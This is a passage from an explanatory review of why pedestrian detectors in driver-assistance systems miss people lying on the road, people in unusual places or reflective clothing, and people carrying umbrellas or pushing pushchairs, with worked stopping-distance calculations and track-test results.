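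At close range, a depth sensor gets many more points from a body on the floor. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes a method that uses only depth data from a Microsoft Kinect, recorded with 15 people in two laboratories. The sensor reaches 5 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a third of a second.

Radar may overlook someone lying still on the road. It measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, which helps to separate people and vehicles from their surroundings. Many systems give little weight to echoes from stationary objects, such as signposts and crash barriers, because otherwise the car might brake for a drain cover. A person lying still is also stationary, and lacks the swinging arms and legs that make a walking person's echo distinctive. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road*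 (Barua and Hitosugi, 2026) states that a body on the ground is hard to tell from debris by radar, but it gives no measurements, and the system it describes has no radar.

A thermal camera detects heat, so it works at night, when four in five of these crashes happen. Barua and Hitosugi expect the body to be 10 to 30 degrees Celsius warmer than the road. That is probably too high, because they start from the body's core temperature of about 37 degrees, whereas the camera measures skin and clothing. The difference shrinks further if the road is hot or the person is dangerously cold. In Barua and Hitosugi's simulations, 38 percent of the misses involved heavy rain with standing water, and 27 percent involved people partly hidden by parked vehicles. Warm debris caused 44 percent of the false alarms.

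### How late is too late?

A detector that eventually finds the person may still do so too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards someone lying in its lane. The system needs 0.5 seconds in total to process the images, decide to brake and build up pressure in the brakes, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is

v × t + v² / 2a = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

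If the detector first finds the person at 15 metres, the car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes take hold and has 8.1 metres left:

impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1) ≈ 8.9 m/s ≈ 32 km/h

The same calculation for other distances shows how much the last few metres matter. The right-hand column adds Koh and colleagues' estimates of how the odds of death, meaning deaths divided by survivors, rise with speed:

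| Distance at first detection | Impact speed | Odds of death relative to the lowest speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | The car stops in time | – |
| 20 m | 11 km/h | 1.8 times |
| 18 m | 22 km/h | 3.0 times |
| 15 m | 32 km/h | 8.4 times |
| 10 m | 44 km/h | 16.8 times |

The odds come from real crashes and take account of the victim's age, the type of vehicle and other factors. They are not probabilities, and they are only a rough guide when applied to a calculated impact. Even so, braking can save a life when it fails to prevent the collision. (The paper's abstract gives the odds for 10 to 20 km/h as 31.8, evidently a misprint for the 1.8 in its results.)

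Most of the detection rates below describe single images, but an approaching car takes several. If low beams light up the person at 40 metres, a car at 50 km/h has about 1.4 seconds before it reaches the 20.7-metre mark, enough for about 14 images at ten per second. If each image were an independent try, a detector that misses the person in 80 percent of images would have a 96 percent chance of finding them at least once. The real chance is lower because the pose, clothing and light hardly change in 1.4 seconds, so a detector that misses the person in the first image is likely to miss them in the next.

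### Detectors built for fallen people

Researchers have trained detectors specifically for people on the ground, but they lack enough real pictures for training. *Fallen person detection for autonomous driving* (2023) explains that photographing enough people lying on roads in use is too dangerous. The team therefore generated synthetic training images and tested the detector on two sets of real ones, which include shadows, poor light and partly hidden people.

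The team scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, averaged over settings that range from finding few people to finding many. The new detector scored 0.815 and 0.753 on the two sets, compared with 0.528 and 0.543 for the baseline. This is a large improvement, and because the test images were real, it is the most useful of these results for road vehicles. The scores don't show what percentage of people the detector finds, how far away it finds them, or how often a car would brake for a harmless object such as a bin bag.

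*VFP290K* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a much larger dataset of fallen people, which comes from outside the car industry and is intended for uses such as CCTV, security and health care. It contains 294,714 frames from only 178 videos, an average of more than 1,600 per video. Neighbouring frames show the same person in the same place, so the dataset is far less varied than its size suggests. Security cameras also usually look down from a height, so a body on the ground appears at nearly full length, while a car's camera looks along the road and gets a much flatter view.

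The highest figures come from AFODS, a system that combines a thermal camera, a near-infrared camera with its own invisible lighting, and ultrasonic sensors. Its developers, Barua and Hitosugi, have published two papers on it with conflicting descriptions of what they tested.

In *Advanced Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion System for Detecting Falling Humans*, Barua and Hitosugi (2025) describe track tests in which a pneumatic rig dropped an adult or child dummy into a vehicle's path, 20 metres ahead. They list 320 trials, 20 for each combination of two speeds, two dummies and four conditions (daylight, darkness, rain and fog). They report that their sensor-fusion system, AFODS, detected 98.2 percent of the dummies at night, against 21.4 percent for an ordinary camera system.

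In their 2026 paper, Barua and Hitosugi reproduce results from the same 320 trials but call them simulations, and say that nobody has evaluated a physical prototype. The 98.2 percent figure now applies to clear daylight. The night figures are 95.6 percent on a dry road, 89.4 percent in rain and 84.7 percent in fog. It seems safest to treat all of these as simulation results.

Two of the reported figures raise further doubts. In the 2025 paper, an average of 46 milliseconds passed between the start of the dummy's fall and the braking command. A body in free fall drops about one centimetre in that time, so the figure probably measures how long the software takes to process its input, not how long it takes to recognise that someone has fallen. The 2026 paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.4 to 98.8 percent for clear daylight. An interval that narrow would require more than a thousand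 independent trials, so the calculation must have counted something other than the 320 trials, perhaps individual images.

The comparison between sensors is more informative than the headline figure. Barua and Hitosugi ran several detectors on the same simulated test set:

| Sensors | Detector | People found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | MobileNet-SSD v2 | 21.4% | 14.8% |
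| Ordinary camera | YOLOv5-S | 34.7% | 11.2% |
| Ordinary camera | YOLOv7-Tiny | 52.3% | 8.6% |
| Thermal camera | YOLOv7-Tiny | 78.9% | 4.7% |
| Thermal and near-infrared | YOLOv7-Tiny | 91.6% | 3.2% |
| Thermal, near-infrared and ultrasonic | AFODS | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The 21.4 percent comes from one small research detector, although Barua and Hitosugi present it as the performance of standard driver-assistance systems. Another detector scored more than twice as high with the same kind of camera. None of the rows describes a production car. For people who are already lying on the road when the car arrives, Barua and Hitosugi consider 91.6 percent the appropriate figure, because part of AFODS recognises the motion and sound of a fall. The ultrasonic sensors are also unlikely to explain an advantage in braking, since they reach only 4 metres.

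If the simulation is realistic, replacing the ordinary camera with a thermal one helps more than any other sensor change in the table. That is plausible, but more than a third of the dataset's images of people are synthetic, and how warm a simulated body looks depends on the settings the simulation's makers chose. Testing with real dummies wouldn't resolve this uncertainty unless someone heated them realistically, and the 2025 paper notes that its dummies did not vary in temperature.

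Barua and Hitosugi also estimate how much the risk of death in a single collision might fall with earlier detection. Their model converts the detection delay into an impact speed and the speed into a risk of fatal head injury. At 50 km/h, that risk falls from 66.2 percent with no detection to 0.7 percent with AFODS on a rainy night. The injury part of the model relies on crash data for upright vehicle occupants, as they acknowledge, so it may be badly wrong for someone under a wheel. The braking part is too pessimistic because it assumes that the car always arrives two seconds after the person becomes detectable, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Their own figures are 27.8 metres of warning, a delay of 0.8 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². With the stopping formula above, these give a stopping distance of 23.2 metres, so the car stops in time, whereas their model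 predicts that it hits the person at 15 km/h.

These studies are also not all independent. Hitosugi is an author of both casualty studies and both AFODS papers, and Barua has applied for a patent on the system. A separate group did the 2023 study with synthetic training images.

None of these studies involved driving a production car towards a person or dummy already lying on the road. Existing tests of production cars concentrate on upright people. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), for example, describes a pedestrian target that crosses the car's path at a right angle.

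### A proposal for clearer reporting

In a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Barua proposed a checklist for research on non-upright pedestrians. The checklist, NUP-REPORT 1.0, has 30 items covering the person's posture, the scene, the sensors and data, the model, its performance and the vehicle's response. Barua asks researchers to report results separately for postures such as lying face down, lying on one side, crouching, sitting and falling, and to avoid putting images of the same event or person in both the training and test sets. Barua also asks them to state whether each result was measured, simulated or calculated, which the two AFODS papers show is needed.

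Its most useful idea is to count misses by event instead of by image. Researchers would set in advance the point after which detection is too late, and count anyone the system has not found by then as missed. At 50 km/h, under the assumptions used earlier, that point could be 20.7 metres from the person. A detector that first finds someone at 15 metres would succeed on an ordinary image benchmark but fail by this measure.

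NUP-REPORT contains no new experiments and sets no pass mark. Barua wrote it alone, without a panel of experts, and no other laboratory has yet validated it.

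## Does it matter where the person is and what is around them?

A detector's score for a box depends partly on what surrounds the box. The surroundings usually improve detection, especially of people who are far away, but they can make it worse when someone appears where the training images show hardly anyone. A person's location also affects path prediction, for example when someone crosses the road outside a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did.

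The evidence on detection comes from running research detectors and vision-language models on photographs, edited photographs and simulated scenes. None of it comes from a driver-assistance system or a driverless car, and most of the experiments moved household objects and animals rather than pedestrians.

### How the surroundings get into the score

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each value in the later layers depends on a wide area of the image. When the network scores a box, pixels outside the box therefore affect how it represents what is inside. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* with a half-hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but became "cat" when they also blanked out the background inside it. When they then put random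 noise outside the box, the label became "dog", although the cat's own pixels were the same throughout.

Training rewards a network for using these traces because they carry real information. Bayes' rule shows how much they can matter:

odds that a box holds a person = odds from the scene × strength of the evidence in the box

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier such a patch of pixels is if a person is there than if nobody is. With invented figures of 20 for a blurry upright patch and 10,000 for a sharp view, the probability of a person comes out as follows:

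| Place | Odds from the scene | Blurry patch | Sharp view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pavement | 1 to 4 | 83% | 99.96% |
| Middle lane of a motorway | 1 to 400 | 5% | 96% |

A detector doesn't do this sum explicitly, but one that fits its training data well will behave roughly as if it did. With a threshold of 0.5, it would detect the blurry person on the pavement but miss the one on the motorway, and it would detect both in a sharp view. So an unusual place reduces detection most for people who are already hard to see, including many who are still far enough away for the car to stop. The detector also learns its odds from the training images, so if nobody in them stands on a motorway, it may learn odds far lower than the real ones.

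Surroundings also indicate how large a person should appear. On a flat road, with a level camera, the distance cancels out:

height in the image = distance from feet to horizon in the image × person's height / camera's height

For the camera used earlier, 1.4 metres above the road, a 1.7-metre adult whose feet are 47 pixels below the horizon should be 57 pixels high. A detector that has learned this rule can reject a 20-pixel post at the same spot. But the rule fails when the ground isn't flat. If the same adult stands on a one-metre wall 30 metres ahead, their feet are only 13 pixels below the horizon. The rule predicts a figure 16 pixels high at that position, but the adult is still 57 pixels high.

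Some detectors don't use such a rule. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the false alarms of their 2016 Caltech detector that it needed a view of larger structures and a rough estimate of height.

### Objects in the wrong place

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of place by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, using images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In one test, they moved an elephant across a picture of a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN that was among the strongest detectors of its day found the elephant in some positions, missed it in many others and called it a chair in one. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book and change a chair's label to "couch".

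Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes around the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5. This happened in 20.6 percent of positions, often because the pasted object covered something. Where it covered none of the other objects, the share was 4.5 percent. A detector could therefore miss a pedestrian because of an object that doesn't cover them, but these figures don't measure how often a detector misses a person who is in an odd place.

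These results also don't prove that the odd combination caused the errors. Pasting leaves hard edges that natural photographs lack, and errors also appeared when the researchers copied an object to another spot in its own picture.

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, avoided the hard edges by rendering 3D scenes. They made 15,773 images of rooms in seven simulated apartments. Each image had one target object, such as a mug. The object stood in its usual place, floated 25 centimetres above it, stood somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom), or floated somewhere unlikely. In other images, the object was two to four times its normal size, or had only a plain grey background or random noise around it. In each experiment, 400 volunteers saw an image for 200 milliseconds and typed a word to name the target.

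The volunteers recognised objects less accurately in the wrong surroundings. For small objects, accuracy was lower when the object floated in an unlikely place than when it had no surroundings. Enlarging an object also reduced accuracy, even though larger objects should be easier to recognise, presumably because the object no longer matched the size of everything around it. CRTNet, a network that the team designed to combine an object with its context, showed much the same pattern.

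The team also used an older set of 2,259 photographs, many with pasted objects, for which they report exact figures. These are the percentages of medium-sized objects that people and networks named correctly:

| | Original photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Almost no surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
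| CRTNet | 91.5 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
| DenseNet | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of pasted picture, since both have artificial edges. When the scene didn't suit the object, Faster R-CNN lost 14 points, humans 27 and CRTNet 36. DenseNet, which received only the object and a few pixels around it, lost 7, so some of the loss probably comes from the pixels right beside the object and the rest from the wider scene.

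Bomatter and colleagues gave every network the target's bounding box, so the networks only had to name the object, not find it. The equivalent error in an automated vehicle would be to locate a pedestrian correctly but label them "other".

In the same photographs, context helped most with small objects. For the smallest ones, Faster R-CNN named 24.9 percent correctly in the original photographs and only 7.2 percent with the surroundings almost gone. For the largest, the figures were 71.5 and 64.6 percent.

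Zhang and colleagues found a less consistent benefit for pedestrians. Adding context lowered the log-average miss rate of one detector by about 5 points from 35 percent, but did almost nothing for a detector that started at 19 percent. The better detector may already have been using the surroundings, or may have needed them less. People who appear small in Caltech images are often blurred or badly exposed, but neither blur nor low contrast was associated with low detection scores, so the researchers attribute the difficulty of detecting them to a lack of pixels. To compensate, they recommend using the surroundings and neighbouring video frames as well as the person's own pixels.

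### Tests from 2025

Newer models have learned from far more pictures than the models in those experiments, but they still have trouble with objects that don't fit the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested this without editing any photographs. They took 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture of a baseball field contains a baseball bat, and then asked about a less expected object in the same picture, such as a vehicle. When the right answer was no, they instead asked about something the scene made more plausible, such as a sheep in a field that contains only a cow.

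Four vision-language models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the new ones. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false reports, and guessing would score about 50. Li and colleagues argue that only the context can explain the drop, because the pictures are identical. However, the two sets of questions concern different objects, and the unexpected objects may also be smaller or more hidden than the expected ones.

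Results from Li and colleagues' main benchmark partly answer this objection. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about objects that are present and 1,000 about objects that are absent. The researchers compared it with POPE, an older benchmark in which objects mostly fit their scenes, and grouped the objects by size. GPT-5 found 94.3 percent of the large objects in POPE but 84.3 percent of those in the new benchmark. The figures were 88.5 and 71.7 percent for medium objects, and 78.2 and 67.9 percent for small ones. The gap is therefore 10 to 17 points even when objects are roughly equal in size, although the out-of-place ones could still be more hidden.

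Two open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes, took the same test:

| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 11% |
| OWLv2 | 37% | 19% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8% | 45% |

Grounding DINO missed few objects but reported nearly half of the absent ones as present, which would cause a lot of unnecessary braking in a car. Extra training on 600 similar questions mainly made another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, less likely to report absent objects. The share of present objects it found rose only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

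Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to add unusual objects to pictures of streets, then ran four open-vocabulary detectors and an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the results. The wording of the detector's prompt mattered a great deal. An earlier version of Grounding DINO missed 16 percent of 3,539 added objects when the prompt was "object" and 54 percent when it was "something on the street".

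The team then chose several scenes and painted random objects at 2,000 positions in each, to separate the effect of location from that of the object. Misses clustered in certain parts of the road. The clusters remained in a further test in which every object was a robot, so Mütze and colleagues consider location more important than the kind of object. The weak areas differed between scenes, prompts and detectors, with no blind spot common to all scenes, so a driver or a pedestrian could not guess where they are.

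Every painted object had a box of 100 by 130 pixels, wherever it stood. With the camera from the earlier examples, an object 130 pixels high would be 65 centimetres tall if it were 5 metres away and almost 4 metres tall if it were 30 metres away. Some of the blind spots may therefore be places where the object had an implausible size.

Real people in unusual places may also be farther away or more hidden than people on the pavement, so the place itself may not be what causes a network's errors. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) proposes a way to separate such causes. The researchers studied 24,424 appearances of simulated pedestrians and a network that labels every pixel. The network did worse on some of the simulator's 3D figures than on others. To find out why, the researchers paired each appearance of one figure with the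 most similar appearance of another, matching them on distance, visibility, size and position in the image. If the difference in performance shrinks sharply after pairing, the figure itself is probably not the cause. The figure was responsible in only some cases. Researchers could pair people in usual and unusual places in the same way, instead of comparing everyone on a motorway with everyone on a pavement.

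### The edge of the image and the angle of view

Detectors do worse near the edge of an image. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided COCO images into five nested zones and measured average precision in each on a scale from 0 to 100. DETR, a detector from 2020, scored 45.7 in the innermost zone and 29.8 in the outermost, which covers 36 percent of the image. Even YOLOv5-m, which had the smallest gap of the detectors tested, fell from 46.7 to 36.0. These scores combine 80 object classes, with no separate figure for people.

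Position itself doesn't seem to cause the worse results for objects near the border of an image. The researchers cut out 14,976 objects from another dataset, scaled them to one size and arranged them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. The middle square did not produce the best results. Objects from the centre of their original photographs produced better results wherever the researchers put them, so border objects must look different. One likely difference is that the frame cuts off part of many of them. Border objects are also rarer in training, because photographers aim at what interests them. When Zheng and colleagues gave a detector fewer training examples from the border, the gap widened, and when they did the same for the centre, it reversed.

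The gap may differ in driving images, because nobody aims a car-mounted camera at a particular person. In pictures of people with and without safety helmets, the gap was only about two points.

The edge also matters more at low speed. If a person and a car are on a collision course, both moving steadily and at right angles, the person stays at the same angle from the car's direction of travel:

angle = arctan(walking speed / car's speed)

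If a pedestrian crossing at right angles at 1.4 metres per second is on course to collide with a car doing 50 km/h, they appear about 6 degrees from the car's direction of travel, close to the middle of a forward camera's image. At 10 km/h, the angle is about 27 degrees, which is close to the edge of the image if the camera covers 60 degrees. Poor detection at the edge therefore matters mainly when the car is driving slowly, such as in car parks, or turning at junctions.

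The angle from which the camera views the person matters too. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, filmed a person standing still for a minute at each combination of three distances (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), eight angles and three camera heights (0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 metres). They ran Faster R-CNN on the videos and averaged the confidence scores of all boxes labelled "person". These are the widest ranges they found when only one factor changed:

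| What changed | Lowest mean confidence | Highest mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Angle | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Camera height | 0.57 | 1.0 |

Confidence dropped clearly when the person stood side-on to the camera, which is consistent with the higher miss rates for people seen from the side in the EuroCity images. But Shams and colleagues report extremes, and many positions scored close to 1.0. An average over boxes also leaves out every frame in which the detector found nobody, so it can't be converted into a miss rate. All three distances are shorter than the 20.7 metres that a car at 50 km/h needed to stop in the earlier example, so the measurement is more relevant to parking than to ordinary driving.

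### Overlapping boxes

In a crowd, a detector can find a person and then discard the detection. Many detectors first produce several boxes around each person, then remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class whose overlap with it (IoU) exceeds a limit, often 0.5, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In its usual form, it compares only boxes and scores, so it can't distinguish a duplicate from a second person close behind the first.

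Suppose two adults have boxes like those in the earlier IoU example, 40 pixels wide and 100 high. If one box is offset sideways from the other by 10 pixels, their IoU of 0.6 is over the limit and the software deletes the one with the lower score. If the offset is 15 pixels, it keeps both. For people 1.7 metres tall, those 5 extra pixels represent less than 10 centimetres, so a small sideways step can change whether the software detects one person or two.

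Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep the second person's box but also let through more duplicates, which are already common. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the Caltech detector's false alarms that overlapped a real person were second boxes around someone it had already detected.

Deleting the box around one of two people who walk together may do little harm, since the car should brake for the other. It is more dangerous when an adult waits at the kerb and a child steps out from behind them. The detector keeps the child's box only once it overlaps the adult's box little enough, and tracking then has to estimate the child's speed from scratch. Lidar helps because its boxes are three-dimensional, and two people can't occupy the same patch of ground. DETR and related detectors learn to return one box per object, so they don't need to delete overlapping boxes.

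When a detector misses someone standing in front of a parked car, the main cause is probably mixed features, as with the cat that became a zebra, rather than suppression. The person's box also contains pieces of door and wheel. At 30 metres, that box might be 17 by 57 pixels and the car's 60 by 50, which gives an IoU of at most about 0.27, probably too low for suppression. Someone beside a pole could be hard to detect because of mixed features too. The Caltech detector's false alarms on vertical structures are the opposite error, so they don't show how often a pole makes a detector miss the person next to it. None of the experiments described here measured either situation separately.

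They did not measure reflections either. A reflection in a shop window, like a printed or projected figure, has the shape of a person but is not one. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the Caltech annotations, they had annotators mark posters, statues and other human shapes as regions to ignore. If a benchmark treats reflections the same way, it does not penalize a detector for marking them as people, even if a car using that detector would brake for each one.

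## Do clothing, carried objects and wheelchairs matter?

Clothing can affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, and carried objects probably can too. There is also reason to expect problems for wheelchair users, but these have hardly been measured. None of the evidence comes from driverless cars. The evidence on clothing comes from track tests of AEB, a driver-assistance function, in production cars. A few track tests also cover umbrellas and bags. The evidence on wheelchairs and canes comes from research models, simulated images, some pictures from the internet and one anecdote.

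### Reflective strips on a test track

Drivers can recognise a walking person from the movement of a few bright marks on the wrists, knees and ankles. Psychologists call this the perception of biological motion. Road workers' clothing uses this with retroreflective strips, which shine in headlights because they send light back towards its source. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) examined whether such strips also help AEB. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, supported the work.

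The test used three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. At night, each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

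The crosswalk was either unlit or lit by lamps to an average of 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all of these combinations. Two further conditions tested high beams, with the mannequin in black and no road lighting. There were 26 conditions in total, with up to three runs in each. The researchers ended a condition early if a car ignored the mannequin twice in a row or almost stopped twice in a row.

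The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Forester in 2 percent of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction with low beams, where 100 percent means that the car always stopped in time:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
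|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
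| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams, the CR-V slowed by 40 percent for the mannequin in black, the CX-5 by 68 percent and the Forester by 100 percent.

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the mannequin with strips, however bright the lamps were. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84 percent for a mannequin in plain black, but did not slow when strips were added. When the mannequin wore the reflective jacket, the CR-V never slowed, while the CX-5 mostly did better than it had with plain black.

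Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because each figure is based on at most six runs and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. For example, the CR-V slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20 lux.

The Forester almost always coped with the strips, but its one collision was probably worse than IIHS reported. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80 percent in that run. But the 82 percent in the table is an average over all the runs with strips at 10 lux, and the car slowed by 100 percent in every other run in that group. The Forester's 53 runs fit a pattern of two in each of the 26 conditions, plus one extra after the failure, which would make five runs in that group. For five runs to average 82 percent, the car must have slowed by only about 10 percent in the failed one, which means an impact at about 36 km/h. The Forester's overall average of 98 percent fits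 this too, since a single run at 82 percent would have left that average above 99.

### Why would strips hide a person?

IIHS says it isn't clear why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled. At least three explanations are possible, and each accounts for some of the results in the table.

One possible explanation is overexposure. In headlights, a retroreflective strip is far brighter than the black cloth around it, so the camera may record the strips as shapeless glare, or shorten its exposure so that the rest of the body disappears into the background. This could explain why 20 lux of road lighting made no difference, since the strips would have cancelled the benefit of the lamps. However, the jacket has much more reflective surface than the strips, and the CX-5 still slowed by more than half for it.

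A broken outline would explain the CX-5's results better. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips on black clothing as a segmented form instead of a whole person. The jacket shines as a single torso-shaped patch. The CR-V did not respond to the jacket either, but a detector that depends on legs may also register a bright torso above dark legs as a broken outline.

The training data may also have contained too few people in reflective clothing. Kidd and Spivey say the standard specification for test dummies may encourage makers to tune AEB narrowly to one appearance. In the usual IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Unfamiliarity can't be the only cause, though, because the CR-V had its best results with white clothing, which those dummies don't wear either. A network may also have learned that reflective bars belong to barriers and roadside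 posts, which would make the strips evidence that the wearer isn't a person.

The test results don't distinguish between these causes, because the test recorded the cars' behavior but not their camera images or detector outputs. Repeating the test with ordinary white tape in place of the strips would break up the mannequin's outline just as much, but without the glare. If a car braked for the tape but not for the strips, that would suggest overexposure was the cause.

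Radar evidently didn't make up for the camera's failure. All three systems used at least one camera and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that didn't respond to the strips had both. Strips on clothing should barely affect a radar echo, so the software in that car presumably brakes for a pedestrian only if the camera data also indicate one.

The results cover three cars, one adult mannequin, one speed and a right-angled crossing, so they show that the problem exists in cars on sale but not how common it is. Road workers' strips are also usually on bright orange or yellow cloth, and Kidd and Spivey did not establish whether the cloth would keep the outline intact.

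### Replies and a later test

Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People in Reflective* (2025) printed replies from both makers. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse the findings but called the testing "non-standard". The testing was non-standard by design, because pedestrians don't all wear what standard tests use. Neither maker offered a cause for the results.

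Nobody seems to have published a retest of the same three models. The closest thing is the October 2025 test by AAA, the American motoring organisation, which used four other cars and the clothing that road workers actually wear. Its mannequin had a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, in the highest class of the American standard (ANSI Class 3). The cars drove at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting. These are the runs in which each car avoided the mannequin at night:

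| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In total, the cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing, so the outfit made almost no difference on average. The Accord, however, responded in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothing but neither warned nor braked in any of the five with the high-visibility outfit. If clothing had no effect on the Accord, all three responses would still fall among the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve by chance. That is weak evidence by itself, but the CR-V's failures in the IIHS test strengthen it, since Honda makes both cars.

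In daylight, the Accord avoided the mannequin in all five runs with the same high-visibility outfit, so neither the unfamiliar garment nor the pattern of strips can be the whole explanation for the failures at night. Night conditions must also contribute, either because the strips dazzle the camera or because the cloth between them is too dim to show a continuous outline.

These counts don't always measure automatic braking. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, which slows an electric car noticeably. In daylight, with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned in all five runs but never braked automatically, and it avoided three collisions only because of this slowing.

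Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep advising pedestrians to wear reflective strips, because drivers can see them and react. IIHS's own figures support this advice. Pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, so someone walking there at night gains more from being visible to drivers than they lose if the strips interfere with AEB. That could change as AEB improves at night. It would also be different for a driverless car with the same weakness, because there would be no driver to see the strips.

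### Umbrellas, bags and pushchairs

An umbrella changes a person's outline more than a coat does. In Canadian track tests of cars from model years 2019 to 2021, all five cars tested with a mannequin that had a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella avoided it less often than they avoided the standard mannequin. Two of them had avoided every collision when the mannequin had the hat, jacket and bag but no umbrella, so the umbrella seems to be why those two did worse. Two of the five also gave their warning earlier than usual but still hit the mannequin more often, so late detection can't explain all the results. Perhaps the software detected an object early but took longer to classify or locate it.

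Clothing colour had no significant effect in those tests. A scooter did not worsen the results for the two cars tested with one, possibly because standing on a scooter leaves most of a person's outline unchanged. The samples were small, as in the other track tests, with about five runs per combination.

Image benchmarks are a poor guide to carried objects because their makers disagree about whether to count these objects as part of the person. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares two widely used datasets. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the area marked as a pedestrian includes any bag they hold or wear, while in COCO it leaves the bag out. Cityscapes also puts suitcases and pushchairs under "stuff", a general category for things that its annotators did not mark as separate objects.

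Such rules can turn a detection into a miss. The standing adult 30 metres away in the earlier example has a box 17 pixels wide and 57 high. With an open umbrella a metre across, the whole figure is about 33 pixels wide and 65 high. If the annotator boxed only the person and the detector boxes the whole figure, the overlap is

IoU = (17 × 57) / (33 × 65) = 969 / 2,145 ≈ 0.45

which is too low to count as a match. For someone pushing a bicycle, seen from the side, a box around both would be about 57 pixels wide, and the IoU with the person alone would be only 0.3. A benchmark would count both people as missed, although a car would have good reason to brake for either box.

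When someone is pushing a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash, the car's greater difficulty is labelling them correctly. The two wheels and frame strongly suggest a cyclist, and the car's planning software would not predict that a cyclist will walk across the lane.

The front of a pushchair is about a metre ahead of the adult pushing it, so at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second it reaches the car's path 0.7 seconds before the adult does. If the system tracks only the adult, it will predict the crossing 0.7 seconds too late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time, nearly half the distance it needed to stop in the earlier example.

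Costumes seem to be untested, apart from clothing printed with patterns optimised to fool a particular detector. A large inflatable costume or a long cloak hides the legs and changes the body's proportions, so the results on umbrellas and hidden legs give some reason to expect failures, though they don't show how often these would happen.

### Wheelchairs and canes

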